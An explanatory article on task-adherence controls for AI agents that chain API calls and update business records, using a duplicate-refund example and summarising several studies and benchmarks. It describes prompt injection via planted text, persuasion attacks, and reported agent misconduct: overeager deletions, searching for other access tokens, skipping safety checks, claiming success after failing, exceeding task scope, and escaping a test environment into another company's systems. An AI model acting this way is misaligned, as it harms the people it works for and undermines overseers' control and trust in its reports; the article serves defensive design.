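# Task-adherence controls for AI agents that chain APIs and update records across systems

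## What a task-adherence control is

A task-adherence control compares what an AI agent is about to do with the task a person gave it, then permits the action, blocks it or sends it to a human for a decision. It is needed when a language model can do more than write text. If a chatbot misreads a question about an invoice, the reader can ignore the wrong answer, but an agent connected to the billing system could issue a refund that someone then has to ask the customer to return. Microsoft's setup guide for Foundry, its platform for building agents, applies a similar threshold by adding task-adherence controls when a developer confirms that the agent can take consequential actions, such as sending emails, modifying records or calling external services.

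### The working parts

An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls over several steps. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of the systems around it, reasons about what to do next and makes a call. The result is added to the record that the model reads before its next step. The paper treats each action as a sample from the model's output, given the user's request, that record and any stored memory. The same request can therefore produce different calls on different runs, so an agent that has done a job correctly ten times may still act unexpectedly the eleventh time.

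A *tool call* is one request from the agent to an outside function or API (the interface through which one program uses another). It consists of an action and its *operands*, the values that go with the action, such as an amount, a recipient or a record number. In "transfer $100 to Bob", the action is the transfer, and the operands are $100 and Bob. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Beyond OAuth* and object that the usual permissions restrict the action but not the operands.

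The *orchestrator* is the ordinary software that runs the agent, passes its calls to the tools and returns the results. The language model only produces a description of each call. Nothing happens in any business system until the orchestrator acts on that description, so software can inspect the call first. The *system prompt* holds the developer's standing instructions, such as the agent's role and the company's rules, and accompanies every user's request. An agent's task therefore combines the developer's instructions for all runs with the user's request for the current one.

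Business systems commonly check an *access token* to decide whether to accept a call. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines this as a string representing an authorization that a program has received. It gives the example of a printing service that can fetch a person's photos from another site without learning her password. The token's *scope* is a list of strings, each adding a range of access. Most tokens are bearer tokens, meaning whoever holds one can use it. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a service that receives such a token cannot tell the call the user wanted from any other call the scope allows.

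*Prompt injection* is text planted in data the agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Not every instruction in outside data is an attack. Siu and colleagues contrast a recipe that tells a cooking assistant to bake at 350°F with an email that tells a summarizing agent to send all customer data to an outside address. Both instructions come from unauthenticated sources, but the researchers count only the email as an injection, because only its instruction leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's request.

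A task-adherence control has to catch *off-task calls*, which are tool calls that the assigned task neither asks for nor needs. The definition includes need because people rarely spell out the lookups their requests depend on. Some off-task calls result from an injection. Others are *overeager actions*, which the agent takes to try to help, without any attacker involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the request does not authorize, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places, so an unneeded look at a harmless file does not count. That exemption is reasonable on a programmer's laptop but harder to defend in a customer database, where most fields are sensitive.

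### Content filters, access control and accuracy scores

Three other mechanisms can look like task-adherence controls, and a company may well have all three running already.

A content filter classifies text as harmful or harmless. Microsoft's guardrail documentation lists hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence as content risks, each with a severity threshold that the customer sets, and lists task adherence as a separate risk. The separation makes sense because an agent can go off task without producing harmful text. A violence classifier would not flag a refund request containing only a customer number and an amount, even if nobody wanted the refund. An agent that files abusive messages for a moderation team may also handle text that a filter would flag in every call while doing exactly what it was assigned.

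General access control sets what an agent may do, whatever its task. Sharma and colleagues describe an administrator who caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If a user then says "pay $100 on my behalf", a $499 payment is within the cap but isn't what the user asked for. A lower cap would reduce the possible overpayment, but the administrator sets it before anyone knows the task, so they can't match it to the user's request.

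A task check cannot replace access control. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The employee is not allowed to see the HR database, but the agent has access to it for administrative work. The query matches the request, so a check that only compares the agent's calls with its task would pass it. A rule about whose permissions the agent may use should stop it. Security engineers call this failure, in which a program uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them, a confused deputy. Sharma and colleagues treat task checks and access control as independent layers and expect systems to run both.

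An accuracy score measures whether the agent got the job done. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* has a "Task Completion" evaluator, which grades whether the agent delivered what the user requested, and a separate "Task Adherence" evaluator, which grades whether its actions kept to its rules and assigned task. A benchmark that scores only completion can count a harmful run as a success. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files and a backup holding the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, and the success test passed the run because the trash was gone. Three of the four agent products they tried on this prompt destroyed the backup.

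If an agent deletes one of two trash files, overlooks the other and stops, a task-adherence control will not flag the mistake, because the agent made no off-task call. Anyone buying a control therefore also needs a completion test to catch omissions.

### The whole run and the single call

"Is the agent on task?" can refer to everything it has done so far or to the one call it now proposes. Siu and colleagues separate the two. *Task alignment* concerns the whole run: does the sequence of actions and results still serve the user's objective? *Action alignment* concerns one call: does this action contribute to that objective? (Their framework has two further properties, source authorization and data isolation, which cover who issued an instruction and where information may flow.)

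In their notation, $o_0$ is the objective extracted from the user's request, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of actions and results before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the proposed action. Each test returns 1 for aligned and 0 for not:

$$H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) \in \{0,1\}$$

In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to "suggest some recipes for me". The assistant searches a recipe database, then queries the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. It has permission to read those records, and the run as a whole is still about recipes, so the task-alignment test returns 1. The action-alignment test returns 0 for the medical query because suggesting recipes does not require medical data. The query might well have improved the suggestions, but an agent that may do anything helpful, rather than only what the task needs, can justify reading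 almost anything. The verdict also depends on the request, so the same query would be much easier to defend if the user had asked for recipes that were safe with her medication.

In their example of a task alignment failure, the assistant orders ingredients, then moves on to cookware and adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand. The run has turned into shopping the user never authorized. Adding the skillet would presumably fail the single-call test too, so the two tests overlap more than their definitions suggest.

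The difference in timing is more useful to a builder. The task-alignment test takes only completed steps as input, so by the time it can detect that a run has drifted, at least one off-task call has gone through. A control that must stop a write before it happens has to rely on action alignment. Action alignment also needs the completed steps as input, because without them it could not detect that a refund duplicates an earlier one.

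Both tests are ideals, which Siu and colleagues call oracle functions because they specify what a perfect check would have to know. They expect real systems to approximate these tests with formal verification or a second language model as judge. Even the ideal tests would miss some violations. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later open that repository to all users, with each step serving the task on its own. Siu and colleagues list such combinations as an unsolved problem.

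The framework also treats operands inconsistently. While ordering ingredients, the cooking assistant finds "use payment method ending in 9876" on a recipe page and obeys. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though both alignment tests return 1, since only the user should choose the card. Yet their combined formula excuses an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action passes the action-alignment test, so it would excuse this one. The most likely fix is to apply the single-call test to each operand as well as to the action, because buying the tofu serves the task but nothing in the task supports using that card.

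### How a call leaves the task

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) classifies off-task calls, taking their operands into account. The paper's checking method builds on this classification, which is also useful on its own.

**Wrong tool.** A user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent proposes the tool that sends money, so the user would pay Daniel instead. This category includes both choosing the wrong action and adding one the user didn't request. In Microsoft's documentation for its Task Adherence product, one agent clears a calendar it should only have displayed, and another shares a document it should only have created.

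An agent can choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. For example, the task may require a transfer, but the amount or recipient doesn't match anything in the request or in the results of earlier calls.

**An agent can read an unclear request too broadly.** For example, a user tells the agent to "handle" some pending payment requests, and it pays the overdue tickets. "Handle" could mean paying the requests, rejecting them, or just telling the user about them. She and colleagues say the agent should have presented the requests and asked the user what to do.

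They call a request of this last sort *underspecified*. It lacks information that the context doesn't supply, whereas an ambiguous sentence has several possible meanings as a matter of language. The same request can be clear after the user has explained how she deals with overdue tickets and underspecified in a new session. A check that looks only at the request's wording can't distinguish the two cases, so it will misjudge one of them.

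She and colleagues consider only agents acting on misunderstandings, with no malice involved. But the categories describe the call regardless of its cause, so a payment to the wrong recipient is a wrong operand whether the agent guessed the name or took it from a planted instruction.

### A duplicate charge

In this invented example, a company runs an agent with access to its billing system, its customer records and a chat tool that reaches both staff and customers. A manager writes to the agent: "Customer 4471 was charged $240 twice for March. Refund the duplicate, note it on the account and tell the account manager."

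The task needs six calls:

| System | Call | Operands | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | List charges | Customer 4471, March | Read |
| Billing | Refund a charge | Number of the duplicate charge, $240 | Write |
| Customer records | Open account | Customer 4471 | Read |
| Customer records | Add note | Customer 4471, text about the refund | Write |
| Chat | Look up user | Name of the account manager | Read |
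| Chat | Send message | Account manager, text about the refund | Write |

The manager asked for the three writes and mentioned none of the reads. Two of the most important inputs, the number of the duplicate charge and the identity of the account manager, aren't in the message, so the agent can only get them from the systems. A control that compares calls only with the manager's words would have to either block the refund or allow it for any charge number. The first read also checks the manager's claim that there is a duplicate. If billing shows only one March charge, the refund is off task, even though the manager explicitly asked for it.

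Now consider four ways the run could go wrong.

The agent refunds both charges, at $240 each. It uses the right tool for the right customer. The only error is one charge number, which results in the customer getting March for free.

The agent *cancels the subscription*, perhaps to prevent another double charge. It uses the wrong tool, since nothing in the request calls for a cancellation.

The agent *refunds every customer with a duplicate*, treating an instruction about one account as a policy. Each refund might be for a real duplicate and the right amount, so the error is visible only in the customer numbers.

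The agent *messages the customer* to apologize. The task includes sending a chat message, but the customer is the wrong recipient. A busy reviewer would approve this variant most easily because it seems polite, but the manager may have had reasons for going through the account manager.

Neighbouring mechanisms often miss these failures. A content filter finds no harmful text in the four runs. A cap of $500 per transaction allows both refunds to customer 4471. A token whose scope includes refunds permits the extra refunds, whether to this customer or to others, though a token without a cancellation scope would stop the cancellation. An evaluator that checks only for the refund, the note and the message to the account manager could pass all four runs.

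### Where a control can act

**Before the run,** the agent can restate the task and wait for the user's agreement. Sharma and colleagues liken this to a travel agent reading back an itinerary before booking. A restatement as specific as "I will refund one charge of $240 to customer 4471" lets the manager catch the company-wide reading before the agent acts on it. Agreement alone doesn't constrain the agent, which can restate the task correctly and still depart from it four calls later.

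The company can put the control **in the credential** by issuing a token that covers only this task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a token that doesn't restrict actions or resources with one that lists the permitted ones. The service checks each request against that list before carrying it out. The list comes from a reviewed file, and the model can't write or extend it. In the refund case, such a token could block the cancellation and requests involving the other customers. Blocking the second refund to customer 4471 is harder because the token would have to name the duplicate charge, and its number isn't known until the first read returns.

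**At the call,** the orchestrator can hold each proposed call while a check compares it with the task. All the operands are first known at this point, and nothing can prevent the write after it. She and colleagues place their guardrail here and have it ask the user when a call looks misaligned. Microsoft's product works at the same point. In *Keeping Agents on Track*, the post announcing it, katelynrothney (2025) leaves the developer to choose whether to log the mismatch, block the call or escalate it to a human. If the developer only logs the mismatch, the product is just a monitor, because the refund still goes out.

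**After the write,** a reviewer or an automated evaluator can check the record of the run for off-task calls that got past the earlier checks and start a *compensating action*, a later call that reverses the effect of an earlier one. How much this can undo depends on the system. Staff can quickly delete a mistaken note from the account, but reversing the second refund means charging customer 4471 a third time for the same month's bill, and a message she has already read can't be unread.

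## Finding where a workflow agent can leave its task

Staff can't undo every write, so before launch a builder should know which calls could do lasting damage and what might lead the agent to make them. The first step is to list every tool the agent can reach, including those the task doesn't need. If the billing connection can cancel subscriptions, that action belongs on the list even though it isn't one of the six calls the refund takes.

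The builder marks each tool as a read or a write, then traces each value used in a write to its source. A value may come from the user's message, a field that a business system fills in, text that outsiders can edit, or the model's own guess. In the refund, the $240 comes from the manager and the charge number from billing, while the model composes the note. If the account record contains old emails or chat messages, customers wrote part of what the agent reads, and any of them could have planted an instruction. Finally, the builder records the worst plausible outcome of each call and whether staff could reverse it.

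### Four causes of off-task calls

A worst outcome is easier to imagine with a cause in mind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a control for the company's coding agent and gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Its examples, adapted from an internal incident log, come from software work, but most have obvious counterparts in billing or customer records.

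Overeager actions come first. One user asked for a cleanup of old branches, which are separate lines of work on shared code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A third ran a deployment command that failed a preliminary check, so it ran the command again with a flag that skips the check. Anthropic also puts attempted migrations on a production database in this group. (A migration changes how a database is organized, and the production database is the live one.)

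These calls are hard to catch because each looks like ordinary problem-solving. For example, if billing rejected a $240 refund as over its limit, a refund agent might get around the limit by issuing two refunds of $120.

The second cause is an honest mistake, in which the agent takes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing, or someone else's branch for its own. In a case from the log that seems to fit, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague. In a customer database, an agent could make the same mistake with two companies that have nearly the same name.

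Prompt injection is the third cause, and each system a workflow agent reads is another place it can encounter it. The agent can also spread the injected text when it updates records. If it copies a customer's message into an account note, the next agent to open that account reads the message as part of the company's own records.

The fourth cause is a model with a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for such goals. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model exceeded the authorized scope of its tasks in those tests without checking back and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*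 also reports that OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. The 2026 cases extend the first cause to include inaccurate reporting and far greater reach, but they do not clearly establish the fourth.

Blocking a call has the same result whatever caused the agent to make it. Anthropic makes this point about its own control, which it tuned to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. The control still misses some of these cases, as the section on checking models explains. The cause does matter for the risk list, because each cause leads to different entries. Overeagerness suggests looking at what the agent might do when a call fails, honest mistakes suggest looking for records that resemble each other, and injection suggests looking for text that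 outsiders can write.

### How one wrong value spreads

In a chain, the output of one call becomes an input to the next, so a single wrong value can spread through several systems. *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications, gives an example. An agent has to mark the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" as won and email a notice to the right team. The customer database contains three platform deals, for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. One spreadsheet has two exchange rates for the euro and another has two tiers for the account, and in both cases only the newest row counts.

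If the agent uses the right rows, it values the €120,000 deal at $156,000 and sends the notice to the executive team. If it uses the older exchange rate, the notice gives the value as $132,000. If it uses the older tier, the notice goes to the vice president of sales. The worst mistake is to pick the wrong Meridian at the start. The agent then marks another company's deal as won, and later lookups return accurate data about the wrong company. None of the systems would report an error, because every call is valid.

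The same could happen with the refund. Suppose the agent mistypes customer 4471 as 4417 in its first call, and 4417 also has two charges for March. The agent then refunds 4417, adds the note to 4417's account and messages 4417's account manager. A reviewer who compares billing, customer records and chat will find that they agree. To catch the error, someone has to compare the customer number with the manager's request, preferably at the first call that uses the number.

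Long chains also give errors more chances to start. If each call is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, all $n$ calls in a run are right with probability $p^n$. For an agent that gets 99% of its calls right over a run of 30 calls:

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

About one run in four would then contain at least one wrong call. For the six-call refund, 94% of runs would be clean. To get 99% clean runs over 30 calls, the agent could make only about one error in 3,000 calls. Thirty calls is a realistic number. In tests of simulated office work, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reports an average of 29.8 tool calls per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 43.9 for OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

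Errors are often not independent, however. One wrong customer number makes the next several calls wrong too. Suppose wrong calls always come in groups of five, and the average is still one wrong call in a hundred. A 30-call run then contains 0.3 wrong calls on average, or 0.06 groups, so about 94% of runs are clean. That looks better than the 74% for independent errors, but each bad run now has five wrong calls, probably spread over several systems that someone has to repair.

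Errors also recur from run to run. A stale spreadsheet row that misleads the agent today will probably do so again tomorrow, so an error rate that looks random may come from a few kinds of request that fail nearly every time. A builder who tests one easy request a hundred times won't find them. Some errors can be corrected during a run. When a business system rejects a malformed call, the agent can fix the call and still complete the task.

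The formula doesn't apply to prompt injection, because an attacker chooses which call goes wrong and can reuse a planted text that works.

### What AutomationBench found

Shepard and Salimans built AutomationBench at Zapier to test agents on work that spans several applications, and published it in April 2026. It simulates 47 business apps with about 500 endpoints, the addresses where an API accepts particular requests. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. In each task, the agent receives a single instruction, can take up to 50 steps and cannot ask questions. It has one tool for searching the API documentation and another for sending requests.

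The grader checks only the data in the simulated apps when the agent stops, not the agent's steps. The agent passes only if every check succeeds, with no partial credit. Some checks test for changes that must not occur, so the benchmark is useful for judging task adherence as well as completion.

In one published task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to consult a priority policy, mark the lower-priority one as rescheduled, and post a summary in one Slack channel. The calendar event has priority under the policy because the company's chief technology officer is attending. An outside partner has emailed to ask for the opposite result, but under the policy the agent should ignore such requests. Six of the task's eleven checks test for unwanted changes. The agent fails if it marks the calendar event as rescheduled, alters any of four other entries that resemble the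 right one, or posts in the general channel.

The best model in April, Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT 5.4 at 7.6%. Agents claimed success in most of their failed runs (72% for Opus, 84% for GPT 5.4 and 91% for Gemini). They also gave up on searches too early, assumed data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet, or processed part of a list and reported the whole list as done. An agent's closing message is therefore poor evidence that it finished its task or kept to it.

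The scores are low partly because Shepard and Salimans deliberately made tasks harder. They started from real customers' workflows and, when models found a task too easy, added irrelevant data, misleading names and overriding rules. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 97%. On the hard tasks, small models reached roughly 80 to 100% when they received hints about which endpoints to call and where to find parameter values. The agents could evidently send the requests but had trouble finding the right endpoint and the right record. Work at a company whose records contain duplicates and outdated rows is closer to the hard tasks than to the simple ones, though a 9.9% score doesn't mean that an agent would mishandle nine refunds in ten.

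The models also fail on different tasks. Gemini failed about 70% of the tasks that Opus solved, and vice versa. A builder who switches models should go through the risk list again, even if the new model has a similar score.

Scores have risen quickly since April. In November 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claimed first place overall for that model with 56.3%. In early December, the best scores by business area on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43% in human resources and 46% in support to 65% in finance and 68% in both marketing and operations. These scores came from different models and settings, so no single agent achieved them all. The comparison with April is also rough, because the leaderboard now uses version 1.0.6 of the benchmark.

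*Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, separates what an agent left out from what it wrongly changed, which Zapier's pass rate doesn't do. The benchmark uses Zapier's private tasks and nearly 12,000 checks. A check is an objective if the agent has to bring something about, and a guardrail if the condition already holds at the start and the agent must not break it. Every model in the July launch broke guardrails, from 0.46 times per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. The top entry, Claude Fable 5 with another model filling in on some tasks, completed 73% of the objectives but scored only 48.6%, because the score counts objectives completed without a guardrail violation.

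By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* showed Gemini 4 Neon with about 94% of objectives completed and a score of 79.3%. Violations thus cancelled about a sixth of the leading entry's completed work, compared with about a third for the leading entry in July. Despite this improvement, as agents get better at finishing tasks, a larger share of their remaining failures are the kind that task-adherence controls are meant to stop. Several weak models on the same page have no violations, presumably because they change so little, so a low violation count is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

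Both scoring methods can miss departures from the task. If an agent reads a file it doesn't need, or makes a wrong change and then reverses it, the final data can still be correct.

Shepard and Salimans also tested the models with other sets of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6% of tasks with the full APIs, 12.8% with Zapier's own simpler tool descriptions and 14.3% with only the Zapier tools that the task required. Haiku 4.5 passed 1.5%, 2.0% and 3.8% in the same three setups. The first step mostly changes how the tools are described. Only the second removes the tools a task doesn't need, and it accounts for about a third of Gemini's gain and most of Haiku's. Removing unneeded tools seems to help the agent do its work, and it also shortens the risk list.

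### Why a good system prompt is not enough

The easiest protection to add is a rule in the system prompt, such as "Refund only the duplicate charge." The rule may deter some overeager calls, so it is worth including. It can do little about honest mistakes, because an agent that misidentifies the duplicate will refund the wrong charge even when it tries to follow the rule. It also may not stop prompt injection, because everything else the model reads during the run can influence its actions too.

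In *ASTRA*, Hazan, Mathov and colleagues (2025) at the software company Intuit measured how well models keep to such rules when someone tries to make them break one. They simulated ten agents, including a coding assistant, a customer service assistant and a delivery drone. Together the agents had 37 tools and 53 rules in their system prompts, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The tools returned fixed or controlled responses, so the researchers could attribute a failure to the model and not to a faulty connection.

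They then ran 140 attacks. Some used persuasion, such as a claim to be an administrator, an invented emergency or an assurance that it was only a test. Others hid instructions in a tool's response. About a third simply asked for something the rules didn't allow. An agent failed if it did something forbidden, called a tool that didn't exist, gave a tool invalid parameters, obeyed an instruction in a tool's response, or disclosed its own instructions.

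The thirteen models blocked between 24% and 89% of the attacks. Size was a poor predictor of how many a model blocked. The 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 3.3 blocked 88%, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, blocked 54%. Resistance to general jailbreaks, which try to get harmful text out of a model, was no better a predictor. Llama scored 95% on that test and Granite scored 29%, so someone choosing a model for a billing agent can't rely on its jailbreak score.

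Across all thirteen models, the correlation between the two abilities was −0.38. The paper suggests that they may be at odds, but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Hazan was more cautious than the paper when interviewed for Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*. He called the correlation low and said the two abilities don't inherently conflict. He suggested that training a model heavily on one can erode the other, but described this as only an assumption. The correlation with rule-following in ordinary chat was higher, at 0.67, so a chat test gives some information about how an agent will behave with tools, but not enough to replace a test with the tools connected.

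The study tested only open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so its block rates may not apply to the much larger models that companies often use for agents. The test also has only ten legitimate requests alongside its 140 attacks, and the score counts only blocked attacks, so a useless model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Better prompting can help somewhat. Hazan and colleagues cite Nakash and colleagues, who found that repeating the most relevant part of a policy at each turn worked better than repeating the whole policy. But even the best model in the ASTRA tests let through about one attack in nine. An attacker whose first message fails can often send another, and one success may be enough if the agent's next call is a payment.

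The security practitioners in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reach a similar conclusion. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, compares relying on a model's good behavior to guarding against insider threats by hiring only nice people. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises putting limits in the systems the agent connects to as well as in its instructions. If the agent's account can't delete production data, the prompt's wording doesn't matter for that risk. He also recommends checking results against system logs that the agent can't alter, a sensible check given how often the AutomationBench agents reported success after failing.

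Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for a report published in August 2026, and 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% (about 19% of all respondents) reported a measurable effect on the business, such as exposed data or lost money. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports these results and notes that the work was done for Cequence Security. As a security vendor, Cequence has an interest in a high number. The 65% figure also depends on what each respondent counted as out of scope, which could range from a stray lookup to a deleted database.

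The answers about existing controls may be more informative, since companies have less reason to make themselves look careless. Of the respondents, 48.5% felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least access necessary. Authorization was checked by 34.2% when an agent tried to take a specific action. Another 37.6% relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21.3% on permissions that carry over from one task to the next. A periodic review might find a wrongful refund, but probably weeks after the customer received the money.

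### The risk table for the refund

The table below applies the method to the duplicate-charge refund. It includes the subscription cancellation, assuming the billing connection makes it available. It also includes the reads because the agent can use a wrong result from one of them in a write.

| Call | Worst outcome | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| List charges | The agent picks the wrong customer or charge, and the later calls repeat the error | Yes, until a write uses the result |
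| Refund a charge | Money goes to the wrong customer, or the right customer gets March for free | Partly; the company has to ask for the money back |
| Open account | The agent follows an instruction that an outsider planted in the record | Yes, until the agent acts on it |
| Add note | Staff or another agent later rely on a false account of the refund | Yes, until someone relies on it |
| Look up user | The agent selects someone else with the account manager's name | Yes, until the message goes out |
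| Send message | A customer's billing details reach an outsider | No |
| Cancel subscription (not needed) | The customer loses a service they wanted to keep | Partly; staff can restore the service but not the lost time |

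## Writing down what the task permits

The risk table shows what the refund agent could do, whereas a *task permission* defines what it may do for one request: which actions it may take, on which records and with which operands. Software must be able to decide whether the permission allows a proposed call, so "refund the duplicate" isn't precise enough. The permission also has to specify whether the agent may refund either of the two charges or only a particular one, and whether it may try again if the first attempt fails.

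### The parts of a permission

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, break a tool call down into the facts that should decide whether it goes ahead. These are the people and programs on whose authority the agent acts, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope someone delegated, the time and session, and the evidence of where the values came from. For an agent that writes to business systems, a workable permission has seven parts:

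| Part | In the refund |
|---|---|
| Actions | Refund a charge, but not cancel a subscription |
| Records | Customer 4471 only |
| Operand limits | Exactly $240 |
| Number of uses | One refund |
| Order | List the charges before refunding one |
| Conditions | Refund only if billing shows two matching charges |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after the run starts |

Builders could easily forget to limit how many times a permission can be used, because each call looks fine by itself. A permission to send the account manager a message about the refund also permits a hundred such messages unless it sets a maximum. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of allowed calls as one of the two main gaps in current systems. Expiry also matters, because an agent following a planted instruction can use last week's permission if it still works.

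Order, counts and conditions depend on what has already happened, so the software that checks calls must keep its own record of the run. With that record, the permission can describe the charge whose number is missing ("the later of the two matching charges"), and the software can fill in the number when billing returns the list.

### Templates and administrators' rules

A company that often refunds duplicate charges can write the permission once as a template, with blanks for the customer, month and amount. Staff can review and test the template before any agent uses it, and nothing the agent reads during a run can change it.

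*Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested how well fixed permissions contain an agent, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 128 invented scenarios. When the models had read planted instructions and the token carried no limits, between 8.9% and 37.8% of their decisions led to a harmful call. With a fixed list of permitted actions and resources, none did, and the list never blocked a permitted call. However, the researchers wrote the permissions for scenarios they already knew, so the result doesn't show how well a template would work for a request its author hadn't foreseen.

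If a model fills in the blanks, it should be given only the manager's message, and ordinary code can check that "4471" and "$240" appear there.

Administrators can also write rules in a policy language. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) mention Cedar, a language for detailed authorization rules, but consider existing policy languages unsuited to agents whose needs change during a run. The larger obstacle is probably labor, since nobody can write new rules by hand for every request. Administrators' rules work best for limits that apply to every task, such as "never refund more than $500". Even these rules need careful writing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policy writing error-prone, despite tools that check the rules for type errors and overlapping conditions.

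A company can combine general rules with a task permission. Progent checks the general rules first and uses the task's own rules only if no general rule applies, so a company-wide ban holds for every task. But a company-wide rule allowing refunds up to $500 would also override the task permission, and the agent could refund both of customer 4471's charges even if the task permission forbade it. General rules should therefore mostly be bans, and the task permission should define what the agent is allowed to do.

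### Progent: a model writes the rules

Progent is a system in which a language model writes a new permission for each task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. It also has a fallback for blocked calls: end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. Forbidding rules take priority over allowing ones, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A run proceeds as follows:

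1. A model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes the initial rules.
2. Ordinary code checks every call the agent proposes against the current rules.
3. After a call, a model judges whether its result might make new rules necessary. The model sees the request and the call but not the result, so text planted in the result can't affect this judgment.
4. If so, a model writes revised rules, this time with the result in view.
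5. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the revised rules with the current ones. If they allow nothing new, Progent applies them. Otherwise, they need approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading emails and posting messages. This widens the permission and needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, and the change takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model responds by proposing to add the email-sending tool, the solver detects the widening and the approver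 can refuse it.

Progent's rules check only the current call, so they can't express a count or an order. A rule that lets the agent message the account manager will still allow it after the message has been sent. A revision could remove the rule, but step 3 is meant to skip calls that bring in no new information, and Shi and colleagues' example of such a call is sending an email. A builder who adopts Progent should therefore add a separate counter for writes.

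Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with attacks planted in the data. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark of agent attacks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

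These main results come from a setting that approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore stopped no attacks in those runs, and the reduction came from the rules themselves. The initial rules alone, with no revisions, lowered the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. Refusing all widenings reduced attacks further than approving them all, and a careful human reviewer reduced them to zero.

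Testing only against fixed attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of the benchmark that rewrites its attacks based on what has worked. Of five defenses that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

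CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has a model write the whole plan before it reads any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent may make.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. The privileged model doesn't see what they return.
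3. When the program needs something from free text, such as an address in an email, a *quarantined* model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The program fixes which tools the agent calls, how many times, and in what order. If it contains one refund outside any loop, the agent can make only one refund. Planted text can still change a value, for example by supplying a false address, and the tags and policies are meant to catch such changes.

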